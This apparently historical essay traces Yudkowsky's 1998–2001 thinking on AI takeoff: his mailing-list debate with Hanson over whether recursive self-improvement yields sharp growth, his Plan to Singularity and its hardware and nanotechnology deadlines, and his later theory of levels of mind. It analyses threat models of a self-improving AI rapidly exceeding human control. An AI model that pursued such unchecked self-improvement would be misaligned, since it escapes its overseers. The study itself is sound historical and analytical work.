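By 24 September Hanson was tired of general remarks about feedback. People had had positive feedback for a long time, Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, wrote, and they had been designing AI architectures for a long time, and neither fact obviously suggested a break with history. After another explanation from Yudkowsky, Hanson tried to restate it as equations, with P for power, O for optimization and I for intelligence. A prime marks how fast a quantity grows:

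- P′ = A(P, O, I), if the AI works only on better hardware
- O′ = B(P, O, I), if it works only on faster code
- I′ = C(P, O, I), if it works only on its own intelligence

Each function gives the speed of progress at the AI's current levels of power, optimization and intelligence. An AI that divides its time among the three tasks makes progress on each in proportion to the time it spends on it.

"Exactly," Yudkowsky replied. He wrote this letter the same day, but by mistake he sent it only to Hanson, and the list did not see it until he forwarded it on 1 October. When all three rates are zero, he explained, the AI has bottlenecked. For an early AI he simplified the model. He did not think it could do research on chips, so he usually took A to be zero and P to be constant. The AI then raises I until it gets stuck, raises O until it gets stuck, and alternates between them. For the steps in I,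 he defined the gains as a series:

- first gain = C(P, O, I)
- second gain = C(P, O, I + first gain)
- third gain = C(P, O, I + first gain + second gain)

The total improvement is the sum. Yudkowsky expected this sum to be finite, so even a successful AI would eventually hit a bottleneck on a fixed machine. He wanted to know whether the AI could design nanotechnology before that point, because it would then no longer be limited to that machine.

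Yudkowsky's example starts with an AI that has 10^13 ops of computing power, human-level optimization and enough intelligence to design architectures. He thought it would get stuck only when its optimization was far beyond human and its intelligence was transhuman, by an amount he could not specify. It could then develop nanotechnology, even though its computing power would still be 10^13 ops.

The figure is surprisingly low. It was about seven times the speed Bostrom reported for the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, so the trend would supply such a machine within a few years. It was also only a ten-thousandth of the 10^17 ops Yudkowsky had estimated for the brain in 1996. He may have since lowered that estimate, or he may have expected an AI to write code thousands of times more efficient than a brain, but he did not say which. He also gave no values for the function C, so the example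 reflects his expectations rather than a calculation.

### Whether feedback must be flat or sharp

When Hanson asked for an argument that a breakthrough was plausible, Yudkowsky gave a mathematical one. He claimed that for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y), in which the growth of a quantity depends on its present level, "yields a curve which is either flat or sharp", meaning that the gains either peter out or sustain themselves.

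The claim is easier to test on the series. If each gain is r times the one before, and r is less than 1, the total is the first gain divided by 1 − r. The total is twice the first gain when r = 0.5, ten times when r = 0.9, and a hundred times when r = 0.99. When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The claim is right that there is a threshold, which is at 1, and that a small change in r near it makes a big difference to the total. But there is no gap between small totals and large ones. If every value of r from 0 to 1 were equally likely, 40% of cases would give a total between two and ten times the first gain.

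The series also leaves out time. If r stays at exactly 1 and each step takes a month, the AI improves by the same amount every month. Its progress is linear, even though it meets Yudkowsky's condition for the Transcend Point.

The equation y′ = y^a, which includes time, also allows steady growth. The table gives the time y takes for each of three doublings, starting from y = 1, in arbitrary units.

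| a | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | a straight line |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | exponential |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | infinite at time 1 |

Only the last row is sharp in Yudkowsky's sense, and none is flat. The third row, ordinary exponential growth, is a counterexample from his own letter, where he gave t′ = t as the equation for technological progress when intelligence is constant.

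He then supposed that technology also raises intelligence, and that intelligence sets the rate of exponential growth. He proposed the equation t′ = e^t, which reaches infinity in a finite time. The equation t′ = t² would fit those assumptions more naturally, but it reaches infinity too, so his conclusion is the same. Under t′ = t², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the last row of the table and in his 1996 forecast.

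Hanson objected that even this curve could take centuries to produce substantial growth, depending on its constants. For example, if t starts at zero and t′ = 0.01e^t per year, t becomes infinite after 100 years, but rises by only 0.7 in the first 50 years and by 3.9 in the next 49. The following day he added that growth is slower than exponential if C is concave, so that each further unit of intelligence adds less to the rate of progress than the last. If C is convex, so that each unit adds more, growth is faster than exponential, though it may be very slow for a long time. Many functions are neither, and Hanson asked why a strongly convex C was more realistic than the others.

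Yudkowsky replied that, in programming, an optimization trick works only once, so after a small improvement, repeating it will probably yield nothing more. A big improvement, he argued, frees enough power for the AI to redesign itself, as when a program goes from version 1.0 to 2.0, and the redesign will probably produce another big improvement. He did not believe there was anything between these two cases.

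In response, Hanson granted for the sake of argument that every idea either fails or improves the AI by 10%. The AI would try the easiest and most promising ideas first. As it improved, it would work through ideas faster, but it would also have to examine more of them for each success, and each success would take more work. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the problems get harder. Yudkowsky was delighted by this kind of argument and accepted it for an AI at one level of intelligence. But he compared the whole process to climbing a ladder on which every rung lengthens the climber's arms, so that what mattered was whether the climber could reach the next rung.

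Hanson said that the same reasoning applied to changes of architecture, since people also try the best of those first. Yudkowsky (1998) answered in *Fwd: AI big wins* that each jump in intelligence gives the AI a new list of ideas, and that if it doesn't, the AI has hit a bottleneck. Hanson replied on 28 September that other growing systems also renew their lists of ideas, and that this rarely makes them grow faster than exponentially.

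Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange. A new list makes further progress possible, but it doesn't determine whether the next gain will be larger or smaller than the last. Suppose the first gain is 1, the second is 1.5 times as large, the third is 1.4 times the second, and the ratio keeps falling by 0.1 a step as the easy ideas run out. The gains grow for a few steps, then shrink, and total about 27. By Yudkowsky's definitions, this AI has passed the Transcend Point and then bottlenecked. Whether 27 is enough to reach nanotechnology depends on the size of the first gain and how far away nanotechnology is, both of which were unknown.

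In February 1999 Yudkowsky stated the assumption that his side of the argument depended on. He wrote that around the human level, a very slight increase in intelligence is enough to overcome most major bottlenecks, and he assumed that this was true at every level because he had no better-supported alternative.

His argument from speed was stronger. Yudkowsky thought it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if a process inside a computer took exactly long enough to look slow and steady to people. Computers and brains work at such different speeds that a given version of an AI would probably either use up its potential within hours or need centuries to do so. The argument holds whatever the shape of the growth curve. Even exponential growth looks vertical to a human observer if the doubling time is a minute, and flat if it is ten thousand years.

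The argument depends on the AI doing all the work itself. If the AI has to wait for experiments, as More had said, or for people to correct it, then progress on a human timescale is no coincidence. Eurisko, for example, had depended on regular corrections from Lenat. Yudkowsky allowed for part of this. He wrote that programmers might only be able to work with processes that run at a human pace, and he expected a long period before the breakthrough in which people added computers and adjusted the code.

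Yudkowsky thought the steady progress of human science was a poor guide to what would follow, because he attributed that steadiness to variety among researchers. A society contains many ordinary researchers and an occasional genius, so no bottleneck lasts forever and no run of discoveries continues for long. If all physicists had the same ability, they would make no progress towards Newton's theory until every one of them was a Newton, and would then stop until every one was an Einstein. A single AI would be more like this group of identical physicists. The comparison explains why its progress might come in jumps, but not why the jumps should keep getting bigger.

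A sharp takeoff on a fixed machine therefore needs a ratio r that is above 1, or very close to it, when the AI starts to redesign its architecture. The ratio has to stay there until the AI can develop nanotechnology, even though the AI uses up the easiest ideas first. Each round has to be fast by human standards, with no long waits for people or experiments, and the machine has to be powerful enough that the gains do not run out before then. Positive feedback alone guarantees none of this. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had a measurement of r, though researchers have since tried to estimate it for software. Yudkowsky had told Hanson on 10 September that he would bet all his worldly possessions *against* a real AI following an equation like these, and that his forecast came from thinking through the design.

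### A price in programmers

Once Yudkowsky's forecast depended on a program's design, he could no longer derive a date from the trend in computer speed. In his comment for the colloquium, he wrote that the singularity would come "when we make it". His T-shirts had "Singularity 2005" on them, which he called a target date and not a prediction. His guess agreed with Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030.

His estimate of the cost changed in the same way. In November 1998 subscribers to the Extropians list were discussing the cost of developing a machine that could copy itself, and Yudkowsky wrote that he could build a transhuman intelligence for the same amount. Eugene Leitl, who had disputed his use of Moore's law two years earlier, put the low end of the range at about a billion dollars and asked for a plan and a schedule. On 7 November Yudkowsky answered that he had no schedule and that the figure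 was pure intuition, based on how many programmers and how much time he thought it would take to do everything in *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

This is of little use as a budget, but it shows that Yudkowsky was counting programmers and their time. He did not mention the price of a computer, on which Moravec's dates had depended. Leitl also objected to the words "I could build", arguing that on a project of that size a team would build the AI and Yudkowsky would be an administrator. Yudkowsky told him not to be too sure, although he admitted that he found organizations harder to design than computer architectures. If a seed AI proved impossible, he would work on ways of making people more intelligent, from software for pooling their judgments to brain surgery.

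## The view that hardware must be secured before a deadline, 1999 to early 2000

In 1999 Yudkowsky began to plan around dates again, but he now based them on nanotechnology instead of the speed of computers. He believed that nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity unless a transhuman AI arrived first, so he needed a deadline for finishing the AI. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he announced on 1 January 2000, describes how to meet that deadline. In this plan, the AI's builders have to obtain computing power, just as they have to find programmers and money.

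### A race against nanotechnology

In a letter of 5 January 1999, Yudkowsky warned that someone might release machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything on the planet, known as grey goo, or that the threat of such weapons might start a nuclear war. He argued that deterrence would fail because nanotechnology would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, a country could develop it with less warning, and it gave a bigger advantage to whoever struck first. Another subscriber, Billy Brown, had objected that a nuclear war would only set industry back a couple of decades and the singularity would still come. Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology would probably recover sooner than the Internet, so humanity might do no better in a second race. He put his hopes in an AI built by volunteers, on the scale of the free operating system Linux. He was 19 and felt he had little time,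 because Zyvex, a company working on nanotechnology, "won't wait".

Yudkowsky compared transhuman AI and nanotechnology by their "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) dates, his estimates of when each would arrive at the current pace, without special effort or help from the other technologies on his list. On 1 September 1999 he gave 2020 as the CRNS date for the first transhuman AI, and he used the same year in the plan. For nanotechnology he started from a 1995 magazine article in which Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the idea famous, predicted it for 2015. Yudkowsky's own estimate was a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. After a run of laboratory results and new investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier.

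By these estimates AI would come ten years too late. The plan's target of 2010, or preferably 2005, is therefore a deadline, and Yudkowsky wrote that it was "not the most likely date". To meet it from a start in 2000, researchers would have to make twenty years of progress in ten years or five, which is two or four times the current pace. He thought this was feasible because AI needed programmers with desktop computers and compilers, not laboratories, which made it cheap to speed up. He ruled out uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, because its CRNS date was 2040 and extra money would speed it up less.

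Yudkowsky could aim for an unlikely date because he judged an action by how much it changed the probabilities of good and bad outcomes. If an AI in 2020 would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, a small chance of having one by 2010 was worth more than a good chance of having one by 2020.

The deadline depended on Yudkowsky's estimate for nanotechnology, which turned out to be badly wrong. Nobody had built Drexler's kind of molecular assembler by 2020, the end of Yudkowsky's 95% range. A reviewer of one of his later books held the error against him in The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), quoting an early claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The estimate in the plan was less definite, but he gave little basis for it and admitted that he had skipped over where his CRNS dates came from.

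### Keeping chips in demand

A desktop computer might be enough to write the AI, but Yudkowsky did not expect it to be enough to run it. On 2 June 1999, a reader of *Coding a Transhuman AI* asked whether he had started building the AI. Yudkowsky answered that he needed massive hardware, volunteers who could write a new kind of software, and the will among computer people to do it. He was mostly working on the first two, and thought the hardware industry was "in serious jeopardy".

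Yudkowsky worried that demand for faster computers would weaken. As he explained in the plan, the cost of a chip factory keeps doubling along with the power of the chips, so manufacturers can afford the next factory only if customers keep buying faster computers. Bill Gates had reportedly promised Intel that Microsoft would always write exciting software that would overwhelm Intel's fastest chips. Yudkowsky thought Gates was starting to break this promise, because the programs people wanted already ran fast enough. Weak demand for PCs would also hurt supercomputer development, because manufacturers increasingly built supercomputers from thousands of ordinary PC processors.

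On the Extropians list he suspected that factory costs might break Moore's law within ten years. mark@unicorn.com (1999) replied in *COMP* that the trend was already faltering for another reason. Several chips were months late because the engineers' design tools could not handle their complexity. If that was the main obstacle, stronger demand would have helped only indirectly, by funding better tools.

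Yudkowsky's remedy was *scalable software*, meaning software that gets better, not just faster, with more computing power. An ordinary word processor does the same things sooner on a faster machine, and after a while nobody notices the difference. If a program produced better results on every faster machine, its users would always have a reason to upgrade. He wrote in June that scalable software would have to get into word processors and accounting programs for this to keep Intel in business. He also hoped for programs so useful on a supercomputer that companies would build very large machines and rent them out.

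Moravec had assumed that computing power would keep growing and expected AI to follow. Yudkowsky thought this growth depended on customers, and he wanted AI software to give them a reason to buy.

Yudkowsky's two examples of scalable software were Deep Blue and Eurisko, but only Deep Blue is a clear case. Lenat had concluded that Eurisko needed more knowledge, not more processor time. This matters for the plan because Yudkowsky's AI tools were to resemble Eurisko much more than a chess machine.

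### From a programming language to a seed AI

Yudkowsky worked out the plan backwards from the seed AI. The first product was to be Flare, a programming language in which programs would be easy to annotate with facts about their own parts. The second was Aicore, a series of AI tools that would help people write and debug software. The last was Elisson, the seed AI of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Volunteers and companies would do most of the work, since he thought a mind was too complex for any one project to write with realistic funding. He allowed about four years to attract a substantial number of users and six more for everything else, so the plan would end in 2010. He called all his development times "wild guesses", and by 2001 he had declared much of the scheme obsolete.

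He did not think that fast hardware could replace this work. A seed AI would need a tremendous amount of original code, and he rejected the idea that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would be enough. He argued that this idea arose because the founders of AI had very little computing power and so adopted theories of thought that promised success with very little.

Even so, the available computing power would affect most stages of the work. The first Aicore tools would rely on shortcuts, such as built-in knowledge that the program could neither learn nor change, and his team could remove the shortcuts only as computing became cheaper. He expected even these simplified tools to be slow and use a lot of memory.

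Flare was supposed to help by dividing a program's work among several processors. Yudkowsky estimated that a parallel Flare program would run about ten times slower than an ordinary program on one processor. Even if sixteen processors shared the work perfectly, it would be only 1.6 times as fast as the ordinary program on one. He admitted that nobody would have much reason to buy a sixteen-processor machine until a later stage, the *self-optimizing compiler*, an AI tool that would understand programs well enough to rewrite them for any machine, including its own code.

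He thought this compiler would also change chip design. He believed manufacturers avoided putting a thousand simple processors on one chip because nobody knew how to program them. If the compiler could adapt existing programs, manufacturers could sell such chips, and the largest supercomputers would have a billion processors instead of a million. That would probably be more than enough for a seed AI. But new chips take years to develop, and he did not rely on having them before the deadline.

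### From the Internet to a rented supercomputer

For much of 1999 Yudkowsky hoped to use computers that other people already owned. On 16 May he doubted that spare time on home computers could run Elisson, but he thought it could run a "planetary EURISKO". Everyone would write heuristics for it, and on the first of each month the combined machines would work on a single problem, such as a new theorem or a circuit design.

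By June Yudkowsky had a more ambitious plan, in which the seed AI would have massive hardware backed by Internet-2, a fast research network, and a project like distributed.net to pull it together. Distributed.net was a volunteer project that combined the idle time of thousands of computers. In August another subscriber, Brian Atkins, suggested a market in spare computing time. Yudkowsky warned that this would make seed AIs too expensive to run unless people kept up a tradition of running charity projects on a fixed day each month.

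By 6 December he had given up on running the AI over the Internet. The reasons in the plan are mainly political. A project that needed the public's computers would need publicity and would give governments and protesters an obvious target. He had already polished large parts of a draft based on the idea, but threw them out because too many things could go wrong.

This left Yudkowsky with supercomputers. In the last stage of the plan, a version of Elisson substantially rewrites itself and shows flashes of intelligence, but reaches the limit of the computers available to it. He considered three cases.

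- Adequate hardware is already in the Singularity Institute's basement, and there is no hardware problem.
- The Institute can rent adequate hardware for a few days, for a couple of million dollars. It quietly rents the best machine available and runs the latest version of Elisson.
- Adequate hardware does not exist. The attempt on the best machine fails, and the team continues its research until a significantly better supercomputer becomes available.

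Yudkowsky could worry less about the price of a computer than Moravec had because he needed to rent one for only a few days. He expected a transhuman AI to develop nanotechnology and build whatever it needed next. The rental would still cost a couple of million dollars, about seven times the $300,000 he wanted available to keep the project going for its first three years.

In the last case, hardware again determines the date. If the best supercomputer is ten times too slow and speeds double every eighteen months, the team waits five years. If Elisson is ready in 2005, it runs in 2010, just at the deadline. If it is ready in 2010, it runs in 2015, when by Yudkowsky's estimate nanotechnology has probably already arrived. He gave no odds for the three cases and continued the story on the assumption that the team finds adequate hardware.

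The team would also have to know whether an AI that stopped improving needed a faster machine or had a bad architecture. Yudkowsky's 1998 idea of running an AI for longer to make up for a lack of computing power offers a rough test, since an AI that improves when it runs for longer would probably improve on a faster machine too. But if Elisson failed during a few days on a rented supercomputer, the team would have little time for longer runs and might keep waiting for hardware when it needed a new design.

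Yudkowsky was now more confident about what would happen if the run succeeded. In 1998 he had described a case in which an AI stays at human level for up to ten years. He now called a merely human-equivalent AI a "low-probability event", though he based this on the same model. He wanted the Institute to have a small nanotechnology laboratory ready for the AI, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He believed this would be considerably easier for the Institute to get than its own supercomputer, although he admitted he was no expert on nanotechnology.

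### Blue Gene

On 6 December 1999 IBM announced plans for a computer roughly as powerful as Yudkowsky was hoping for. According to a Reuters report that Clark (1999) copied to the Extropians list in *Blue Gene*, the company would spend $100 million on a machine with more than a million processors, capable of over 10^15 operations per second. It would be 500 times as powerful as any existing computer, take up to five years to build, and first be used to model how proteins fold. Clark estimated that a 500-fold increase should take fifteen years under Moore's law.

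The announcement also counts against part of Yudkowsky's worry about demand. IBM was paying for the machine and designing a new chip for it to solve a scientific problem with medical uses, so it did not have to wait until word processors needed that much computing power.

Subscribers disagreed about how close Blue Gene would come to a brain. Dan Hook used an estimate of 10^17 ops for the brain, which made the machine a hundred times too slow, a gap that would take another ten years to close at eighteen months per doubling. Robert Bradbury replied that by Moravec's figure a brain needed only 10^14, so Blue Gene would be ten times as powerful as a brain. For the neocortex alone, he multiplied 20 billion neurons by 10 to 100 firings a second and got 10^11 to 10^12. This counts each firing as one operation, although a firing sends signals across thousands of synapses. With 5,000 synapses per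 neuron, the number Bostrom had used, the result is 10^15 to 10^16, and Blue Gene would be between a tenth as powerful as a neocortex and equal to it.

Hook concluded from the news that the hardware for AI would soon be good enough while the software was still weak. He also found protein folding disturbingly similar to the design of nanomachines, so he thought a computer like Blue Gene might help nanotechnology first. He considered the chances of a seed AI before military nanotechnology "increasingly dismal", and suggested designing a system for evacuating people from Earth instead.

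Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that he was beginning to include evacuation in his own plans and that Drexler had too much of a head start. But with luck, he thought, reasonably good AI could exist by 2005 and might be enough for a seed AI "given massive computing power". He hoped to rent Blue Gene or a similar machine. He no longer planned to rely on the Internet, so he needed someone to develop massive supercomputers. Even a machine that IBM kept for its own research would be a step towards others that he could rent.

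A few hours later he raised a more serious problem. Blue Gene's processors would have an unusual design and only 57 basic instructions, so ordinary programs would not run on it without being adapted. Yudkowsky expected any half-decent seed AI to adapt its own software to the machine. But he feared that without such hardware the AI might not become able to rewrite its own machine code or, worse, that his team might not be able to develop the seed architecture at all.

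This would undermine the three cases in the plan, because in each of them Elisson already works well enough on a smaller machine to look promising. If the design itself needs a supercomputer, renting one for a few days at the end would be too late, because the programmers would need it for years while they find out which ideas work. At the plan's price of a couple of million dollars for a few days, a year would cost on the order of a hundred million.

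This fear was reasonable. Moravec had argued in 1978 that researchers can learn from crude first attempts only if they have fast machines, and Lenat had needed years of running Eurisko to find a workable structure for its heuristics.

### A design for computers that did not exist

Yudkowsky also had a fallback in case nanotechnology came first. Molecular machines could build nanocomputers enormously faster than existing computers. He proposed that programmers design a seed AI for nanocomputers before the hardware existed to run it. Its methods would be less intelligent than Elisson's, but it would compensate by searching many more possibilities, as Deep Blue did in chess. He called it a "brute-force" seed AI and thought that designing it was the most effective way to prepare for nanotechnology.

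Its main advantage was speed. The finished program could run almost as soon as nanocomputers existed, so the dangerous period between nanotechnology and the singularity would last little longer than the wait for the first nanocomputer. Yudkowsky expected a short wait, because nanocomputers would probably be among the first products of nanotechnology, and engineers might even need them to build the first assembler. He hoped to buy them on the open market or get them from Zyvex, which he regarded as friendly. But in January 1999 he had predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. If weapons came before nanocomputers, the finished program might be useless.

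Yudkowsky was unsure whether a brute-force search could reach human intelligence, but he thought human evolution made it worth trying, presumably because evolution had produced intelligence without any understanding of how it works.

The comparison with chess is less encouraging, because if a program considers every option at every step, the work multiplies with each step it looks ahead. A computer a million times faster can look only six steps further with ten options per step, and two steps further with a thousand, which is a modest number for changes to a large program. A chess program also has clear rules for recognizing a win, while a seed AI has to judge whether a change to its own code has made it more intelligent. Yudkowsky accepted that the brute-force AI would work only if it could understand what needed improving, and programmers would have to supply that ability in the design.

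They would also have to get it right without testing it at full scale, the difficulty he had raised about Blue Gene. They could try small versions on existing computers, but a program that depends on very wide searches might do nothing useful on a small machine. The first full test would come after the invention of nanotechnology, when there might be no time to correct the design.

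## The Institute's view that design is the limiting problem, mid-2000 to 2001

Between the Singularity Institute's founding in July 2000 and the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of *The Plan to Singularity* telling readers that much of it was obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute did not currently intend to develop its AI as open source, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. In the main text he had argued that a private effort would probably be too slow, but he now thought that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one "using fewer resources than previously thought". He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out harder than he expected.

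Yudkowsky did not specify whether the resources he hoped to save were programmers, money or computers. He referred readers to *Coding a Transhuman AI 2* for the new understanding. He had released its first version, 2.0a, on 18 May 2000, two months before the Institute existed, and announced it in a letter with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." His notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, was titled *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* and described the document as an account of how to build a general intelligence and of the special problems of an AI that rewrites itself. Neither announcement contains a hardware requirement, a date or a speed of takeoff.

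*General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001. It supplied the theory of AI behind *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Institute published on 15 June of that year. Yudkowsky (2002) stated the theory most formally in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a book on general AI.

### Five levels of a mind

In the 2002 chapter a mind has five levels, each of which depends on the ones below it.

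1. *Code* is the program's instructions. Its counterpart in a brain is the neurons.
2. *Sensory modalities* are systems such as vision, which handle one kind of input and also supply mental images.
3. *Concepts*, which Yudkowsky had called symbols in 2001, draw on the modalities. An AI with the concept "three" can recognize three objects and also imagine them.
4. *Thoughts* combine concepts, much as sentences combine words, and change what the AI is imagining.
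5. *Deliberation* is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

The same levels appear in *Milestones for GISAI* (General Intelligence and Seed AI), a letter that Yudkowsky (2001) sent on 5 August to SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. In it he explained how programmers would build the levels. The programmers would get the parts to work separately, then make them produce a single thought that they had planned in every detail. They would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they would delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where such a symbol was obviously useful, to see whether the AI could form it without help. He guessed that people could teach the AI tic-tac-toe at around this point. Forming the symbol for "number" would be extremely difficult.

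Yudkowsky thought self-improvement needed all these levels because an AI has to know what its code is for before it can improve the design. For example, a programmer can write a stack, a store that returns the most recently added item first, in several ways. An optimizing compiler can speed up any of these versions, but recognizing that they do the same job requires some grasp of their purpose, which Yudkowsky thought beyond any AI of 2002. A more advanced AI could connect an algorithm to a simple measure of its usefulness, such as how quickly it retrieves the right concept, and use that measure to test new algorithms. To invent a new kind of mental process and fit it into the whole, the AI would also need an idea of what intelligence is and how its own code produces it.

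Computing power could not replace this understanding. Yudkowsky described an early stage at which the AI finds improvements by something like a mechanical search, and wrote that adding computing power at that stage is "an exponential investment for a linear improvement". If each improvement takes twice as much searching as the last, a machine a thousand times faster finds only about ten more in the same time. In a letter of 19 February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving, and 10% into making it benevolent.

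The chapter contains a possible explanation for why a mind with so many parts should need fewer resources than the old plan. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so it had to develop each part of the brain for some other use before general intelligence could appear. Programmers can instead start with crude versions of all the parts, designed from the beginning to work together. Yudkowsky thought the result might be a "complete but imbecilic mind", and that whatever intelligence it had could help build the rest.

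However, he expected this help to be slight at first, with the human programmers making nearly all the progress. Most of the saving would therefore come after the team had built a working general intelligence, which he estimated to be four-fifths of the job.

### Physics envy

Yudkowsky thought earlier AI had failed because its theories were too simple, and he called the cause *physics envy*. Physicists succeed by finding one law beneath many phenomena. Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers had spent most of fifty years looking for a similar law of intelligence. They would pick one feature of the mind, such as logic or the brain's parallel wiring, treat it as the key to everything, promise too much and move on to another. He saw no reason for evolution to have built intelligence on a single principle. The human cortex has 52 distinct areas in each hemisphere. He compared the parts of a mind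 to the organs of a body, in which losing the heart stops the whole system rather than making it less efficient.

Yudkowsky had made a shorter version of this criticism in *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote that one of the great mistakes of AI was to concentrate on skills that people think of as intelligent and ignore the underlying processes that nobody notices because all humans have them.

His evidence in the chapter was the methods that researchers kept using: search trees, neural networks, genetic algorithms and semantic networks (diagrams of linked words). A programmer can write any of these from scratch, without a large existing system to put it in. He thought that Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics were probably at least as general, but almost nobody had reused them, apparently not even Lenat in Cyc. Yudkowsky guessed that this was because the source code was closed and the design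 was far too complex to rebuild in an afternoon. That guess weakens his case a little, because researchers could have neglected Eurisko for its inconvenience without believing in a single key to intelligence.

In *The Plan to Singularity* Yudkowsky had blamed the oversimple theories on the tiny computers of the field's founders. Faster computers would not cure physics envy, which is an intellectual habit. He still treated hardware as relevant to the simple methods, writing that neural networks and evolutionary programs can learn any problem in which small changes bring enough visible progress "relative to available computing power". By that description, the same methods would solve more problems on faster machines. He did not estimate how far this would go, but he was sure that these methods were no substitute for a complete mind.

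### Computing power in the published texts

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asked how much computing power an AI needs and answered, "Nobody knows, and it probably depends on how smart the researchers are." He gave no requirement in ops, and instead claimed that the more computing power researchers have, the less intelligent they need to be.

Yudkowsky pictures the intelligence needed to create an AI as a line that starts far above human level and slowly comes down as computers improve. A row of peaks below the line stands for the best current projects, and AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. In the usual hardware-timed forecast, by contrast, computing power rises to a fixed line, the power of a human brain.

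Both older accounts are extreme cases of this picture. If the line falls steeply near the power of a brain, hardware almost fixes the date, as Moravec thought. If the line is nearly flat, faster computers hardly help and the date depends on the researchers, as McCarthy thought. Yudkowsky did not estimate the slope, so the picture does not give a date. It explains how he could treat design as the main problem and still expect Moore's law to matter.

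Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could build an AI to run on a Pentium III, an ordinary PC processor of the time, would be "vastly smarter than I am". He thought any good hacker might be able to build one with vast computing power. Someone might even create one by accident, he thought, on a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain or a global network a million times as powerful.

He estimated that a single chip in March 2001 could perform about a billion operations a second, and that this speed doubled every couple of years. Parallel machines such as Blue Gene were improving faster. The Internet's total computing power was growing faster still, and he thought a nine-month doubling time probably understated its growth.

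Yudkowsky also expected that more computing power would, other things being equal, mean fewer years of development before a hard takeoff and a higher maximum takeoff speed. It might also allow a takeoff to start from a less intelligent AI. Faster computers make an AI easier to build, but they do not obviously make it easier to build a benevolent one. He therefore concluded that it would be best to create a benevolent AI shortly after AI first became computationally feasible.

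In the 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that a human might have millions or hundreds of millions of times the processing power of a personal computer, and that computing power per dollar was doubling every eighteen months. With his figure of a billion operations per second for a chip, the brain would perform 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second. A personal computer would need 30 to 40 years of doublings to catch up, so if hardware alone set the date, it would match the brain between about 2032 and 2042.

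He pointed out that an AI project did not have to wait for Moore's law. After an important result, new funding might pay for a much larger cluster and give the AI hundreds of times as much computing power. In his slowest case of 1998, an AI stuck at human level had to wait ten years for a hundredfold increase, which a project could now buy at once. Over five million years of human evolution, the part of the brain just behind the forehead grew sixfold relative to other primates, while Moore's law increases computing power by the same factor in 3.9 years. He called this "still impressive," even granted that intelligence is "more software than hardware."

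Moore's Law still played a fair part in the kind of singularity Yudkowsky worked on in 2001 and 2002. He later wrote on his personal website that the kind he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

### The date in January 2001

Yudkowsky was more specific about hardware and dates in his letters than in what the Institute published. In January 2001 a reader named Jim Fehlinger remarked that the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on a breakthrough in software or a major change in hardware, and guessed software.

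On 17 January Yudkowsky replied that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously" late. His main reason was that he no longer imagined the whole human race linking its computers to run a seed AI. A year earlier he had hoped to rent Blue Gene, but he had since worked out how to build one himself on a Beowulf network, a group of ordinary PCs linked to work as one parallel machine.

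He also gave a reason based entirely on hardware. Because neurons run at only about 200 hertz, the brain can take only a few steps in a row before it has to act. Yudkowsky believed that it therefore used most of its parallel power to do at once what a fast processor could do in sequence. He wrote that a spreadsheet would also need massive parallel power if it had to run on a 200-hertz chip. For this reason, he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude".

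The argument for cutting the brain's total number of operations also requires that working in parallel wastes effort. Slow neurons alone do not make the total misleading, because a thousand additions take as many operations when done at the same time as when done one after another. The brain may well waste effort, for example by trying a thousand possible answers at once where a serial program would reject most of them early, but Yudkowsky gave no measurement of this waste and did not explain how he arrived at the size of the cut.

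He also did not say which estimate he had cut. If it was the 1996 figure of 10^17 operations per second, the result is 10^13 to 10^14, a range that includes Moravec's figures and the power of the machine in Yudkowsky's 1998 example. Reaching that range would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running at a billion operations per second. If chip speeds doubled every two years, about 900 to 9,000 would be enough by 2008. A Beowulf network of that size would be large but much cheaper than a computer like Blue Gene.

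This cut is big enough to account for the new date without any progress in design. At eighteen months per doubling, a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in computing power takes 15 to 20 years. Subtracting that from the old forecast of 2025 gives 2005 to 2010, with 2008 near the middle. Yudkowsky did not present the calculation this way, and he ranked the design first among his reasons.

His other reasons had less to do with either. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and cognitive science, commercial AI and public interest in the singularity had also advanced, though less. He used to ask how absurd it was to imagine himself collecting a pension, and now asked when he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity. An early date suits the new question because acting too late is worse than acting too soon, so 2008 was partly a date to plan by. It was still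 a big change from the plan, where he had estimated 2020 for AI at the current pace. That year was now the far end of the range.

### Planning for a takeoff without warning

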